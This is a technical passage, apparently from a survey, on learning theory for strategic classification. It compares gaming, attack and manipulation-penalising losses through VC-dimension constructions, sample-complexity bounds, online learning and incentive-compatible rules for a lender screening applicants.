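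If the same three applicants are gaming, everyone can be accepted under every reversed rule, because each reachable set contains infinitely many points and each rule refuses at most three. The induced class therefore contains only the function that always gives 1, and its VC dimension is 0. So Lemma 2 as it stands does not show that gaming can make a class more complex. Showing this requires rules that accept the coded points instead of refusing them, like those of Filmus and colleagues. Their version also covers attack, because a set of outcomes that Ĥ shatters is always a shattered set of errors on true negatives.

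Combining the two versions reaches the upper limit on the attack-loss dimension. The accepting code is placed on one stretch of the line and the refusing code on another far away, and each rule can use any subset on each stretch, chosen independently. The attack-loss class then shatters a set of six points, with three true negatives on the first stretch and three true positives on the second.

| Class of rules | VC(H) | VC(Ĥ), gaming | VC(Ȟ) | Attack-loss class (AVC) |
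|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept only the coded points | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Refuse only the coded points | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both codes, on separate stretches | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

### From VC dimension 1 to infinity

The table of eight rules works for one n and a limited range of reaches. The main negative theorem of Filmus and colleagues removes both restrictions with a single class of rules on the real line that has VC dimension 1 but induces a class of infinite VC dimension for every reach r > 0.

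The proof first builds a finite block of rules for each n. The block uses n applicants placed far apart on the line and two distances, one twice the other. There is again one rule for each subset S, and it accepts one point near each applicant. For applicants in S, the accepted point is closer than the shorter distance. For the others, it is further away than the longer distance but still far from every other applicant. No two rules share an accepted point. If the agents' reach is between the two distances, exactly the applicants in S can be accepted under the rule for S, so gaming lets the block shatter all n applicants.

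The proof then builds such a block for every n and every integer m, using the distances 2⁻ᵐ⁻¹ and 2⁻ᵐ. It places the blocks along the line without overlap. Each rule belongs to one block and rejects every point outside it. No two rules accept the same point, so the whole class still has VC dimension 1. The agents' reach always lies between 2⁻ᵐ⁻¹ and 2⁻ᵐ for some m, and there is a block for that m and every n, so the induced class shatters sets of every size.

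Earlier examples of such growth relied on less regular kinds of manipulation. According to Filmus and colleagues, Zhang and Conitzer's *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* let the reachable sets differ between people. So did Sundaram and colleagues, who obtained an infinite SVC even for linear rules in the plane, and Lechner and Urner had a similar example for their own loss. In the new theorem, everyone has the same reach, the reachable sets are intervals, and the loss is the ordinary gaming loss. The induced class can therefore be complex even when both the manipulation and the original class are simple.

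In a variant of the theorem, the reachable sets are even simpler by one measure. People can change only the fractional part of their score, so someone at 4.2 can present anything from 4 up to but not including 5. Any two reachable sets are then either identical or disjoint, and the family of reachable sets has VC dimension 1. Filmus and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 whose induced class still has infinite VC dimension.

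No lender would publish rules like these, which accept a few isolated scores chosen to spell out a code. Filmus and colleagues concede that their examples may look artificial, and they give another in which a short formula replaces the hand-picked points. For a whole number a, the rule accepts one point for each whole number y other than 0, namely

y + (the fractional part of √2 · a · y).

If two rules with different values of a accepted the same point, √2 times some nonzero integer would be an integer, which is impossible. So again no two rules accept the same point, and the class has VC dimension 1.

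If everyone can move by a fixed distance r < ½, an applicant at y + ½ can be accepted exactly when the fractional part in the formula is within r of ½. The proof uses applicants at b₁ + ½, b₂ + ½, …, bₙ + ½, where each bᵢ is a whole number much larger than the one before. A very small change in the fractional part of √2 · a barely moves the accepted point near b₁ but can move the one near b₂ anywhere in its unit interval, because the change is multiplied by b₁ in the first case and by the much larger b₂ in the second. A still smaller change then adjusts the point near b₃ while barely moving the first two. Continuing this way shows that, for any number of applicants and any pattern of outcomes, some value of a produces that pattern.

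The formula is less contrived, but these rules still accept only isolated points, and each point's position carries all the information. The theorem rules out any guarantee for gaming that depends only on the VC dimension of H. It does not show whether rules that people would actually use behave this badly, which depends on their shape.

### Why the same dimension can mean different things

A large VC dimension normally means that learning needs many examples. With manipulation, this still holds when the dimension is defined by shattering outcomes under gaming, but it can fail when the dimension is defined by shattering errors under attack.

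The class in Filmus and colleagues' theorem is an extreme case. Its induced class has infinite VC dimension, so its attack-loss class does too. No learner can succeed with this class under gaming, because whatever true labels the n applicants in a block have, some rule in the class gets all of them right. The labels the learner has seen therefore don't help it predict the others.

Under attack, a learner can do as well as the best rule in the class without seeing any examples, by refusing everyone. Every rule in the class accepts only finitely many points, so an attacker can always move a true positive to a point the rule refuses, which makes the rule wrong about every true positive. Refusing everyone is also wrong about them, but it is right about every true negative, so no rule in the class has a lower attack loss under any distribution.

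Both problems have the same shattered set of applicants, but shattering means something different in each. Under gaming, for every assignment of true labels to the applicants, some rule gets all the labels right, so the learner has to find out which assignment is correct. Under attack, the applicants are all true negatives, and for every subset of them, some rule is wrong on exactly that subset. A rule with no errors on half of the applicants may therefore be wrong about the other half, which is a good reason to distrust ERM. But the true labels are known, and an improper learner can use a rule from outside H that gets them all right.

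For the same reason, the equality of SVC and AVC does not make the two learning problems equivalent. Sundaram and colleagues describe SVC as correctly characterising learnability, but their theorem proves only that a finite SVC is sufficient. Whether it is also necessary depends on how preferences relate to labels. If an agent with a given preference may have either true label, shattered outcomes are as damaging as under gaming. An attack ties the preference to the label, so an agent's preference reveals its label, and a class with infinite SVC may still be learnable. Montasser and colleagues are more careful about the attack-loss class, calling its finite VC dimension sufficient for learning but not necessary.

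A finite SVC is sufficient for learning only under the loss used in the proof. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proves that a finite SVC is no longer sufficient when agents truly improve by moving.

The manipulation-penalising loss of Lechner and Urner is another case where a large dimension does not prevent learning. On true negatives it equals the gaming loss, so any set of points that the induced class shatters is also shattered by the errors under this loss. Yet Lechner and Urner proved that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable under it.

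Montasser and colleagues also looked for a kind of shattering that does force a learner under attack to see many examples. In one version, a set of points is shattered only if, for every assignment of labels, some rule gives the right label throughout each point's reachable set. A learner under attack then faces the same difficulty with such a set as with shattered outcomes under gaming. The coded classes shatter nothing in this sense, because none of their rules accepts a whole interval. But shattering few points in this sense does not guarantee that a class can be learned under attack. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class that does not shatter even one point in this way, yet no learner can learn it under attack.

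## How many examples each problem needs

The codes that made simple classes complex had to give each applicant a separate accepted or refused point for about half of the rules, so an unlimited number of rules required an unlimited number of points. If each person can present only a few alternative profiles, manipulation adds little to the number of examples a learner needs, whether people are gaming or under attack. Without that limit, gaming can make a simple class impossible to learn. Attack never makes a class of finite VC dimension impossible to learn, and in the worst case it requires no more examples than ordinary learning.

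### At most k moves

Suppose N[x] contains at most k points besides x. For example, credit scores are whole numbers, so k = 60 if an applicant can shift their score by up to 30 points in either direction. Cohen and colleagues bound the VC dimension of the induced class Ĥ by counting labellings.

If Ĥ shatters n applicants, their reachable sets contain at most n(k + 1) points in total. An applicant's outcome depends only on how h labels the points in their reachable set, so two rules that agree on all these points give all n applicants the same outcomes. To produce all 2ⁿ patterns of outcomes, H must therefore label these points in at least 2ⁿ different ways.

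A class of VC dimension d can't do this for large n. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, it can label N points in at most (eN/d)ᵈ ways when N is at least d, where e is about 2.718. For d = 1 the exact limit is N + 1, which is also the number of ways a threshold can divide N different scores. With k = 60 and d = 1, shattering n applicants therefore requires

2ⁿ ≤ 61n + 1.

The inequality 2^n ≤ 61n + 1 holds for n = 9 (512 against 550) but fails for n = 10 (1,024 against 611). So a class of VC dimension 1 can't shatter more than nine of these applicants after gaming, however contrived its rules are.

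For general d, the condition is 2ⁿ ≤ (en(k + 1)/d)ᵈ. Solving it for n gives

VC(Ĥ) ≤ 2d log₂(e(k + 1)).

Cohen and colleagues use a rougher form of the lemma and state the limit as d log(kd), up to a constant. The sharper form removes the d inside the logarithm. With d = 3, the condition allows at most 23 applicants if each has 10 moves and at most 46 if each has 1,000, so multiplying the number of moves by 100 only doubles the limit.

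Some dependence on log k is unavoidable. For k = 4, Cohen and colleagues' example has four rules and two applicants, A and B. A can switch to any of the profiles A1 to A4, and B to any of B1 to B4, so there are ten profiles including the two original ones.

| Rule | Profiles it accepts | Outcome for A | Outcome for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A3 and B3 | 1 | 1 |
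| 4 | none | 0 | 0 |

No two rules accept the same profile, so H has VC dimension 1, but the last two columns contain all four patterns. This is the same design as the decimal code, with fewer points. When k is a power of 2, it gives k rules that shatter log₂ k applicants. If we place d copies side by side and form a combined rule for every way of choosing one rule from each copy, we get a class of VC dimension d whose induced class shatters d log₂ k applicants.

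Learning under gaming is ordinary learning with Ĥ in place of H, so these dimensions directly give sample sizes. ERM on the gaming loss needs about d log k/ε examples in the realisable setting and d log k/ε² in the agnostic one, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Cohen and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner can do much better. ERM requires the reachable sets of only the applicants in the sample. Evaluating a rule takes up to about k times as long as in ordinary learning, because the lender has to check each applicant's alternatives.

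The same counting argument works for attack, because once the true label is fixed, whether h has attack loss 1 on an applicant depends only on how h labels the points in N[x]. The patterns of errors on n labelled applicants therefore can't outnumber the labellings of n(k + 1) points, so ERM on the attack loss also succeeds with about d log k/ε examples. Montasser gives this proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) and credits the result to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) proves a slightly weaker version, with d log(dk) instead of d log k.

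The lower limit does not carry over in the same way. If A and B are true negatives, the four rules produce every pattern of attack errors on them, but a learner that refuses everyone makes no errors.

### When the lender does not know the possible moves

So far the lender has known which profiles each applicant could switch to. Cohen and colleagues also consider a lender that has only a finite list of candidate manipulation graphs, one of which is correct. During training, the lender sees an applicant's original profile and publishes a rule that accepts every profile except that one. The applicant then switches to one of their alternatives, assumed to be chosen at random, and the lender learns one arrow of the true graph.

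The lender chooses, among the graph and rule pairs that fit the data, one whose graph gives the sampled applicants the fewest moves. Checking only that the graph contains every arrow seen so far isn't enough, because a graph with too many arrows would also pass. The method needs roughly k log G/ε examples on top of the usual d log k/ε, where G is the number of graphs on the list. Some dependence on log G is unavoidable, even when H has VC dimension 1 and nobody has more than one move. The method would be expensive for a bank, since during training it accepts every applicant who has an alternative profile, including those who won't repay.

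### Gaming without a limit on moves

If people can reach infinitely many points, Ĥ can have infinite VC dimension even when H has VC dimension 1. In that case, no learner can succeed under gaming. The proof applies the standard "no free lunch" argument to outcomes after gaming.

Suppose the lender will see m examples, drawn from 2m equally common applicants that Ĥ shatters. A separate fair coin toss sets each applicant's true label. Ĥ produces every pattern of outcomes on these applicants, so however the coins land, some rule in H has zero gaming loss and the problem is realisable.

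The sample contains at most m different applicants, so at least half the population is missing from it. The lender publishes a classifier g, and everyone games it. Each missing applicant then gets an outcome of 0 or 1, which depends on g and so on the sample. The sample contains no information about that applicant's coin toss, so the outcome is wrong with probability ½. The expected gaming loss is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼.

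This is an average over all ways the coins can land, so at least one assignment of labels gives an expected loss of at least ¼. For that assignment, the loss exceeds ⅛ with probability at least 1/7. Ĥ shatters sets of every size, so the argument works for any m and a larger sample doesn't help.

The argument doesn't require g to belong to H, so an improper learner fails too. If Ĥ has finite VC dimension, ERM succeeds and its output belongs to H. In PAC learning under gaming, a class is therefore learnable exactly when its induced class has finite VC dimension, and a proper learner can learn every class that an improper one can. The class that Filmus and colleagues built on the real line has VC dimension 1, but no learner can succeed with it because its induced class has infinite VC dimension.

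The argument also explains the lower limit for k moves. If Ĥ shatters d log₂ k applicants, the lender has to see a large share of them. The factor 1/ε appears when most of the population is a single applicant with a known label and the shattered applicants are rare, because the lender then waits longer to see them.

### Attack without a limit on moves

Under attack, every proper learner can fail on a problem with infinite dimension, even when the problem is easy for an improper learner. Montasser and colleagues prove that proper learners can fail by using a version of the refusing code. Its smallest case has three true positives, at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓, and an attacker can move each of them by up to ⅓. One rule refuses only 1.1, another refuses only 2.01, and the last refuses only 3.001, so each rule is wrong about exactly one of these positives.

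Suppose that only two of the three applicants occur in the population, equally often. The rule that is wrong about the absent applicant has zero attack loss, so the problem is realisable. The lender sees one example, say the applicant at 1⅓. A proper learner can avoid the rule that is wrong about this applicant, but it can't tell which of the other two is absent. It guesses wrong half the time, and a wrong guess gives an attack loss of ½, so its expected attack loss is ¼.

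In the general version there are 3m applicants, and each rule is wrong about exactly m of them. The population consists of 2m applicants, and the lender sees m examples. A proper learner does best by choosing a rule whose m errors all fall outside the sample. Each applicant outside the sample still belongs to the population with probability at least ½, so on average about m/2 or more of the errors fall among the population's 2m members. The expected loss is again at least ¼.

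Montasser and colleagues combine these constructions for all values of m into a single class for which no sample size is enough. Each rule also refuses all the applicants in the other constructions, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a rule from one of them. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1.

Every applicant is a true positive, and the lender can see this from its first example. It still needs to know which applicants exist, but only because it must choose a rule from H and every rule in H is wrong about somebody. An improper learner can accept everyone. In the smallest case, it can also take a majority vote of the three rules, which accepts every point because each of the points 1.1, 2.01 and 3.001 is refused by only one rule.

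The construction also applies to proper learners when moves are limited. Each applicant must have a separate refused point for every rule that is wrong about them, which means 1 point for m = 1, 5 for m = 2 and 28 for m = 3. This number grows exponentially with m, so with at most k moves the construction defeats proper learners given fewer than about log k examples.

### An improper learner that always works

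Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can learn every class of finite VC dimension under attack, whatever the reachable sets are. Suppose some rule h* in H has zero attack loss. For every group of n examples in the sample, where n is proportional to d, their learner first chooses a rule in H that is right throughout the reachable sets of those n applicants. This gives a large pool of rules, each guaranteed to be right only for its own group.

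The learner then enlarges the data by replacing each example (x, y) with the examples (z, y) for all z in N[x]. There may be infinitely many of these, but when two points have the same label and every rule in the pool treats them alike, the learner needs only one of them, which leaves a finite number. Since h* has zero attack loss, it labels all the enlarged data correctly.

Whatever weights the learner puts on the enlarged data, some rule in the pool is right on more than two-thirds of the weight. Ordinary PAC theory guarantees that there are n of these points such that every rule in H that fits them has weighted error below ⅓. Each of the n points lies in the reachable set of some applicant in the sample. The pool contains a rule that is right throughout the reachable sets of those applicants. This rule fits the n points, so its weighted error is below ⅓.

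Boosting combines such mediocre rules into an accurate vote. In each round, the learner chooses a rule in the pool that does well under the current weights, then shifts weight towards the points it gets wrong. After enough rounds, at least five-ninths of the chosen rules are right at each point of the enlarged data. Their majority vote is therefore right everywhere in each sampled applicant's reachable set, so it has zero attack loss on the sample.

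It remains to show that the vote works for new applicants. The VC dimension of the attack-loss class can't show this, because it may be infinite. Montasser and colleagues instead use compression, which means that a small part of the sample is enough to reconstruct the classifier. Each rule in the vote comes from n examples, and a limited number of the rules is enough to preserve the majority. Suppose that c examples determine the whole vote. The other m − c examples then serve as a test. A classifier built from a fixed choice of c examples, with attack loss above ε on the population, passes this test with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᶜ. There are at most mᶜ choices, so the probability that any such classifier passes is at most

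mᶜ (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᶜ.

This becomes very small once m is well above c/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The argument requires only that each example is either right or wrong, so it works for the attack loss as well as for ordinary errors.

In the agnostic setting, there may be no rule that fits the whole sample under attack. The learner then finds the largest part of the sample on which some rule has zero attack loss, and runs boosting on that part.

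### From an exponential sample size to the ordinary one

The number c is proportional to d · d*, where d* is the dual VC dimension. This is the VC dimension with the roles of points and rules swapped, so d* is the size of the largest set of rules in H for which every pattern of acceptances and refusals occurs at some point. The learner therefore needs about d · d*/ε examples in the realisable setting, up to logarithmic factors, and d · d*/ε² in the agnostic one.

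For linear rules, d* is at most proportional to d, so the sample size grows like d². In general, the only guarantee is that d* is less than 2ᵈ⁺¹. For d = 10, the product of d and d* could be about 20,000, compared with 10 for ordinary learning. The learner also needs a lot of computation, because the number of groups it has to fit grows like a power of m whose exponent is proportional to d. Montasser and colleagues conceded that their learner might not be practical, and asked whether the exponential dependence on d was necessary.

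Settling this took seven years. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) constructed an optimal learner and a measure of complexity that determines which problems are learnable under attack, but did not establish how large this measure could be for a given VC dimension. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known sample sizes as exponential. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (August 2026) reduced the sample size in the realisable case to order d/ε. Bagging fits rules to many random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Montasser and colleagues had suggested it in 2019 as an alternative to ERM.

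A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved upper limits of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realisable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one.

Both match the lower bounds for ordinary PAC learning, and neither depends on the reachable sets. An attacker with infinitely many moves therefore does not increase the worst-case number of examples needed, even for classes that no proper learner can learn under attack.

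These results compare the hardest distributions in each problem. For a particular distribution, learning under attack can still require many more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues about two bell-shaped clusters of points with p features. Ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples there, while learning under attack needs at least about √p, ignoring a logarithmic factor. This is consistent with the new limits because linear rules on p features have VC dimension p + 1, so the sample size in the worst-case guarantee already grows with p.

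Attack can also make learning easier than the VC dimension suggests. For example, when an attacker can move anyone anywhere, only the two constant rules are worth considering. Montasser and colleagues give a lower limit that takes the reachable sets into account. They consider n pairs of possible applicants, each with one truly positive and one truly negative member whom the attacker can move to the same point. Suppose that, for every way of choosing one applicant from each pair, some rule in H is right throughout the reachable sets of all the chosen applicants. If a pair is missing from the sample, any answer at its shared point is wrong for one of its two members. The learner therefore needs at least about n/ε examples. The number n is never more than the VC dimension of H, because the rules must give every pattern of labels at the shared points.

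### Why the labels stay simple under attack

The table gives the number of examples needed for the hardest classes of VC dimension d in the realisable setting. It leaves out constants, the dependence on δ and smaller logarithmic factors.

| Moves | Learner | Gaming | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most k | proper | d log k/ε | at most d log k/ε |
| At most k | any | d log k/ε | d/ε |
| No limit | proper | impossible | impossible |
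| No limit | any | impossible | d/ε |

For any given rule, the attack loss is at least as high as the gaming loss. Attack nevertheless stays learnable when gaming does not, because realisability requires much more under attack.

If h* has zero attack loss, it gives the true label y at every point in N[x], including x itself, so h*(x) = y. The true labels are therefore the ones h* gives at people's original features, and a class of VC dimension d can produce every possible labelling for no more than d people. An ordinary learner that ignored manipulation could predict the labels of most new applicants at their original features. It would then only have to extend each correct answer to the rest of the reachable set.

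Zero gaming loss requires just as much of h* on true negatives. But on a true positive, h* may refuse x and nearly everything around it, as long as it accepts one point somewhere in N[x]. In the table of eight rules for the decimal code, every rule refuses all three applicants at their original positions, yet the rules produce all eight patterns of outcomes. The labels that H gives at people's original features say nothing here about who ends up accepted. (Zero manipulation-penalising loss also requires h*(x) = y, which helps to explain why every class of finite VC dimension is learnable under that loss.)

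The same difference determines whether voting works. Suppose more than half of a set of rules have zero attack loss on an applicant x. Each of these rules is right at every point in N[x], so the majority vote of the whole set is also right at every point in N[x] and has zero attack loss on x.

Under gaming, a majority vote can refuse a true positive whom every rule would accept on its own. For example, the accepting rules for {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 3} accept 1.1, 1.11 and 1.101 respectively, and the applicant at 1⅓ can reach all three points. But each point gets only one vote out of three, so the majority refuses everything the applicant can present. True negatives don't have this problem, because if most rules refuse everything in N[x], the majority vote does too.

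The lender could accept points that have less than a majority of the votes. If an applicant can reach at most k + 1 points and at least half of the rules each accept at least one of them, then some point must have at least 1/(2(k + 1)) of the votes. With that threshold, the lender accepts every true positive whom half of the rules would accept, but also accepts true negatives when only a small minority of the rules are wrong about them. With unlimited moves, the threshold would fall to zero.

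### Learning online from manipulated features

Cohen and colleagues use this lower bar in online learning, where there is no separate training period. Applicants arrive one at a time, possibly chosen by an adversary, and the lender publishes a new rule for each one and tries to make few mistakes in total. The relevant dimension is the Littlestone dimension, L. It is the greatest depth of a complete binary tree of points in which each point's label determines the next point and every path of labels agrees with some rule in H. Without manipulation, the best deterministic learner makes at most L mistakes in the realisable setting.

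If the lender sees each applicant's original features before publishing its rule, the limit on mistakes rises only to order L log k, and some classes force that many. This lender can let its rules vote on the applicant's outcome instead of on separate points. If the lender publishes first and then sees only the manipulated features, Cohen and colleagues' learner uses the lower bar and makes at most order Lk log k mistakes. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than L(k − 1). In the hard case for L = 1, the correct rule accepts only one of k profiles, and each mistake may rule out only one profile. The lender could see original features by accepting everyone for a while, but in the online setting every bad borrower it accepts counts as a mistake.

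Choosing rules at random reduces mistakes for a while. Hutton and colleagues study a learner that accepts everyone in a few randomly chosen rounds, to see their original features, and otherwise picks one of its candidate rules at random. Over T rounds it makes at most about √(TL log k) mistakes on average. They also proved that for some classes every learner makes at least about √(TL) or Lk mistakes, whichever is smaller. With L = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the random learner makes about 10 mistakes in the first 100 rounds, while a deterministic learner could make 99. By 10,000 rounds the lower limit reaches about 100, so randomness no longer helps much.

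In the agnostic setting, Hutton and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed rule in a finite class H. On average, their learner makes at most about √(T log |H|) more mistakes than that rule, the same bound as in online learning without manipulation. It has to be improper to achieve this, because accepting everyone is usually not a rule in H. For some classes, a proper learner makes at least about |H| more mistakes than the best rule once T is larger than |H|, which exceeds √(T log |H|) until T reaches about |H|²/log |H|. Being improper therefore helps against gaming when the lender has to learn from manipulated features as it goes, although it never changes which classes are PAC learnable.

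## When learning against gaming can be solved as learning against attack

Every class of finite VC dimension is learnable under attack, but some of these classes are unlearnable under gaming. A lender that expects gaming might therefore want to use a learner built for attack. It can apply that learner unchanged, because a low attack loss guarantees a low gaming loss. It can also redefine the reachable sets so that the attack problem more closely matches the gaming problem. Or it can prevent gaming by publishing only rules that give nobody a reason to move.

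### An attack learner as a safe substitute

A rule with an attack loss of 2% has a gaming loss of at most 2%. Let α be the lowest attack loss in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner outputs a classifier whose attack loss, and so also its gaming loss, is at most

α + C(√(α(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m),

where m is the number of examples and C is a constant. The square root vanishes when α is zero and stays small when α is small. For example, if α is 1%, d + log(1/δ) is 10 and m is 100,000, the expression in the outer brackets is about 0.11%.

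This guarantee holds even if the induced class Ĥ has infinite VC dimension. It is consistent with the proof that no learner can succeed with such a class under gaming, because the populations in that proof can have a high α. With the accepting code, for instance, every rule rejects the true positives at their original positions, so α is at least their share of the population.

A rule with zero attack loss on an applicant gives the same answer everywhere in N[x], so the applicant's outcome doesn't depend on what they do. The lender therefore doesn't need to know what its applicants want.

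The converse fails because a rule can have a low gaming loss and a high attack loss. In the example with honest scores from 0 to 10, every threshold from 4 to 6 has an attack loss of 20%, but the gaming loss falls from 20% at a threshold of 4 to zero at 6. Attack loss therefore gives no basis for choosing 6 over 4. More data won't help, since these thresholds have the same attack loss on the whole population. Learning against attack is a good substitute only when few people are within reach of the boundary.

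### One-sided attack

Lechner and Urner get an exact match by letting the reachable set depend on the label. A true negative can present anything in N[x], while a true positive can present only x. With these sets, the attack loss is the manipulation-penalising loss, which they describe as a one-sided version of the adversarial loss.

They proved that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable under this loss, though sometimes only by an improper learner. For some class of VC dimension 1, every proper learner fails even in the realisable setting. They proved this second result by swapping the labels in Montasser and colleagues' construction. All the applicants are then true negatives, and every rule in the class wrongly accepts some of them, so only an improper learner can refuse them all.

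Lechner and Urner also give a condition under which proper learners succeed. Each rule in H has a set of people whom it rejects at their original features but who can move to a point it accepts. If H and the family of these sets both have finite VC dimension, ERM on the penalising loss works. Linear rules meet this condition when everyone can move by the same fixed distance.

The proof of the theorem's positive part adapts Montasser and colleagues' learner, which enlarges the sample with manipulated copies of each example. For each example x, the adapted learner adds everything in N[x] if the true label is negative and only x itself if it is positive. The rest of Montasser and colleagues' proof needs no change.

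The newer, smaller sample sizes also apply, because the attack theorems allow any nonempty reachable sets, even ones that omit the starting point. We can give each applicant an artificial starting point that records their label, such as "630, did not repay" or "660, repaid". An opponent can reach everything in N[630] from the first, but only 660 from the second. If every rule in H refuses the artificial points, the VC dimension of H is unchanged, and the attack loss from these points equals the penalising loss from the original ones. Ignoring the dependence on δ, order d/ε examples are therefore enough in the realisable setting and order d/ε² in the agnostic setting. The lender needs the labels only for training, since applicants never present the artificial points.

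### The step that fails under gaming

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof shows why the same method doesn't work for the gaming loss. In the realisable setting, their learner runs ERM under the attack loss on every subset of the sample and predicts by a vote of the resulting rules. To bound its error, they leave out one example at a time, train the learner on the rest, and test it on the example left out.

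Suppose q of the m tests fail. For each failure, there is a point zᵢ in the omitted applicant's reachable set where the vote is wrong. At least half of the rules trained without that applicant are wrong at zᵢ, and these wrong rules make up at least a quarter of all 2ᵐ rules. By averaging, at least a sixteenth of all the rules are wrong at q/5 or more of these points.

A rule trained with an applicant is right throughout that applicant's reachable set, so it can't be wrong at zᵢ. A rule with q/5 errors at these points must therefore come from a subset that omits all of the corresponding examples. At most 2ᵐ⁻ᑫᐟ⁵ subsets can produce any one such pattern of errors. But when q is above d, rules in H can produce at most (eq/d)ᵈ patterns on q points. Together, these counts require

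2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)ᵈ,

which is impossible once q reaches 60d. At most 60d tests can fail, however large the sample is. For a class of VC dimension 1 and 6,000 examples, that is 1% of the tests.

The argument works only if a rule that is right about a training example is also right at every point where that applicant might be judged. The penalising loss guarantees this for both labels, but the gaming loss guarantees it only for true negatives. Under the gaming loss, rules that accept a true positive at different points can all be right about that applicant in training, even though most of them are wrong at any particular zᵢ.

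Training on every subset is impossible in practice. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* shows that about d* random resamples are enough, where d* is the dual VC dimension. For a class of VC dimension 10, d* can be as high as 2,047. The paper also proves that for some classes, no learner that relies on ERM under attack can succeed with fewer than d* runs of it, even with unlimited data, whereas three runs of ERM are enough in ordinary learning.

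### Who fits the one-sided version

If true positives don't game, the one-sided version describes the errors the lender actually makes. Lechner and Urner mention a model by Dong and colleagues that makes this assumption, which also suits spam filtering. If some true positives game and others don't, the error rate lies between the gaming loss and the penalising loss, so the one-sided learner still gives an upper bound on it.

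The one-sided version also fits a gatekeeper that considers manipulation by true positives harmful. A university may not want good applicants to join clubs they never attend, even if it admits the right people. For a lender that cares only about who gets a loan, the one-sided version is too strict, because it counts it as an error when a true positive manipulates and gets a loan.

The learnability theorem can also guarantee less than it seems to. With the accepting code, as under attack, a learner can meet the theorem's requirement by refusing everyone, even though some rule in the class accepts exactly the right people under gaming. The one-sided problem is easier partly because that rule no longer counts as good.

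### Rules that nobody gains by gaming

Zhang and Conitzer call a rule h incentive compatible if h(x) ≥ h(z) whenever an agent at x can present z. An agent the rule rejects then cannot present an accepted point, so the induced classifier is h itself and the gaming loss equals the ordinary error rate. The lender can therefore run ERM on the incentive-compatible rules in H. Their VC dimension is no higher than that of H or Ĥ, so learning is possible if either class has finite VC dimension. But the learner is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best incentive-compatible rule in H.

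Under an incentive-compatible rule, a saboteur might still move an accepted applicant to a refused point. If every move can be reversed, this can't happen. The rule must then give the same answer throughout N[x], so the attack loss also equals the ordinary error rate.

Requiring incentive compatibility can make learning possible even without restricting the hypothesis class. Suppose H contains every possible rule, which makes ordinary learning hopeless on an infinite set of features. If a chain of moves leads from x to z, no incentive-compatible rule refuses x and accepts z, so these rules can't shatter the pair. Zhang and Conitzer proved that the VC dimension of all incentive-compatible rules is the size of the largest set of points in which no chain leads from one to another.

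In the paper's opening example, a bank asks customers for a statement of their savings. Customers can hide money in another account but can't overstate what they have. A chain leads from every balance to every lower one, so the dimension is 1, and the incentive-compatible rules are thresholds that accept the higher balances. The required sample size is of order log(1/δ)/ε², with no assumption about which balances predict success.

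This simplicity can greatly reduce accuracy. When everyone can move up or down by one whole number, a chain of moves connects every number to every other, so only the two constant rules remain, with an error of about 50% when the classes are balanced. Yet if exactly the people at 650 or more repay, a threshold of 651 has zero gaming loss, because people at 650 can reach it and people at 649 cannot.

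The difference arises because a person at 649 can present 650, and a person at 650 can present 651, but a person at 649 can't present 651. Zhang and Conitzer proved that requiring incentive compatibility is harmless for every rule exactly when moves are transitive, meaning that anyone who can present y can also present whatever a person at y can present. Suppose a person at x can present some z with ĥ(z) = 1. A person at z can present a point that h accepts, so by transitivity the person at x can too. Hence ĥ(x) = 1, and ĥ is incentive compatible. The lender can publish ĥ in place of h, and the same people get loans without moving. Economists call this the revelation principle.

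Transitive moves don't guarantee that a class is learnable, however. When people can change only the fractional part of their score, moves are transitive, but no chain leads from one whole-number interval to the next. Choosing one person from each interval gives an infinite set with no chains between its members, so Filmus and colleagues could still build an induced class of infinite VC dimension.

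### When the lender does not know the costs

So far the lender has known the reachable sets. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) considers a gatekeeper that must commit to one rule before seeing anyone respond. The gatekeeper knows only a set of plausible cost functions and looks for the rule with the lowest loss under the worst of them. The imagined opponent chooses the costs, while the applicants still want only to be accepted.

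Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that an optimal rule for one cost function can fail badly under another. They construct a population where this happens for any two different cost matrices, which set how hard it is to change each feature. In a simple version, 30% of people have an honest score of 651 and all repay, while 70% have 649 and none repay. If everyone can raise their score by 30 points, a threshold of 680 classifies everyone correctly. If they can raise it by only 20, a threshold of 670 does. A lender that publishes 680 when people can add only 20 points refuses everyone and is wrong about 30% of them. A lender that publishes 670 when people can add 30 accepts everyone and is wrong about 70%.

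Overestimating how far people can move is therefore unsafe under gaming, because the lender then relies on true positives moving further than they can. It is safe under the attack and penalising losses, because larger reachable sets can only raise these losses, so a rule that does well against the larger sets does at least as well against the real ones.

Preparing for both reaches doesn't help with this population either. Any threshold above 679 refuses everyone if the reach is 20, and any lower one accepts all the true negatives if the reach is 30. The lowest error the lender can guarantee is 30%, which it could also get by refusing everyone.

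Worst-case preparation works if the two groups are further apart. If the reach is between a and b, the threshold must be higher than any true negative can get with a reach of b, but low enough for every true positive to meet it with a reach of a. The gap between the groups must therefore be more than b − a. For threshold rules and a reach of at most 30 points, the gaps compare as follows.

| Loss and knowledge of the reach | Gap needed for zero loss |
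|---|---|
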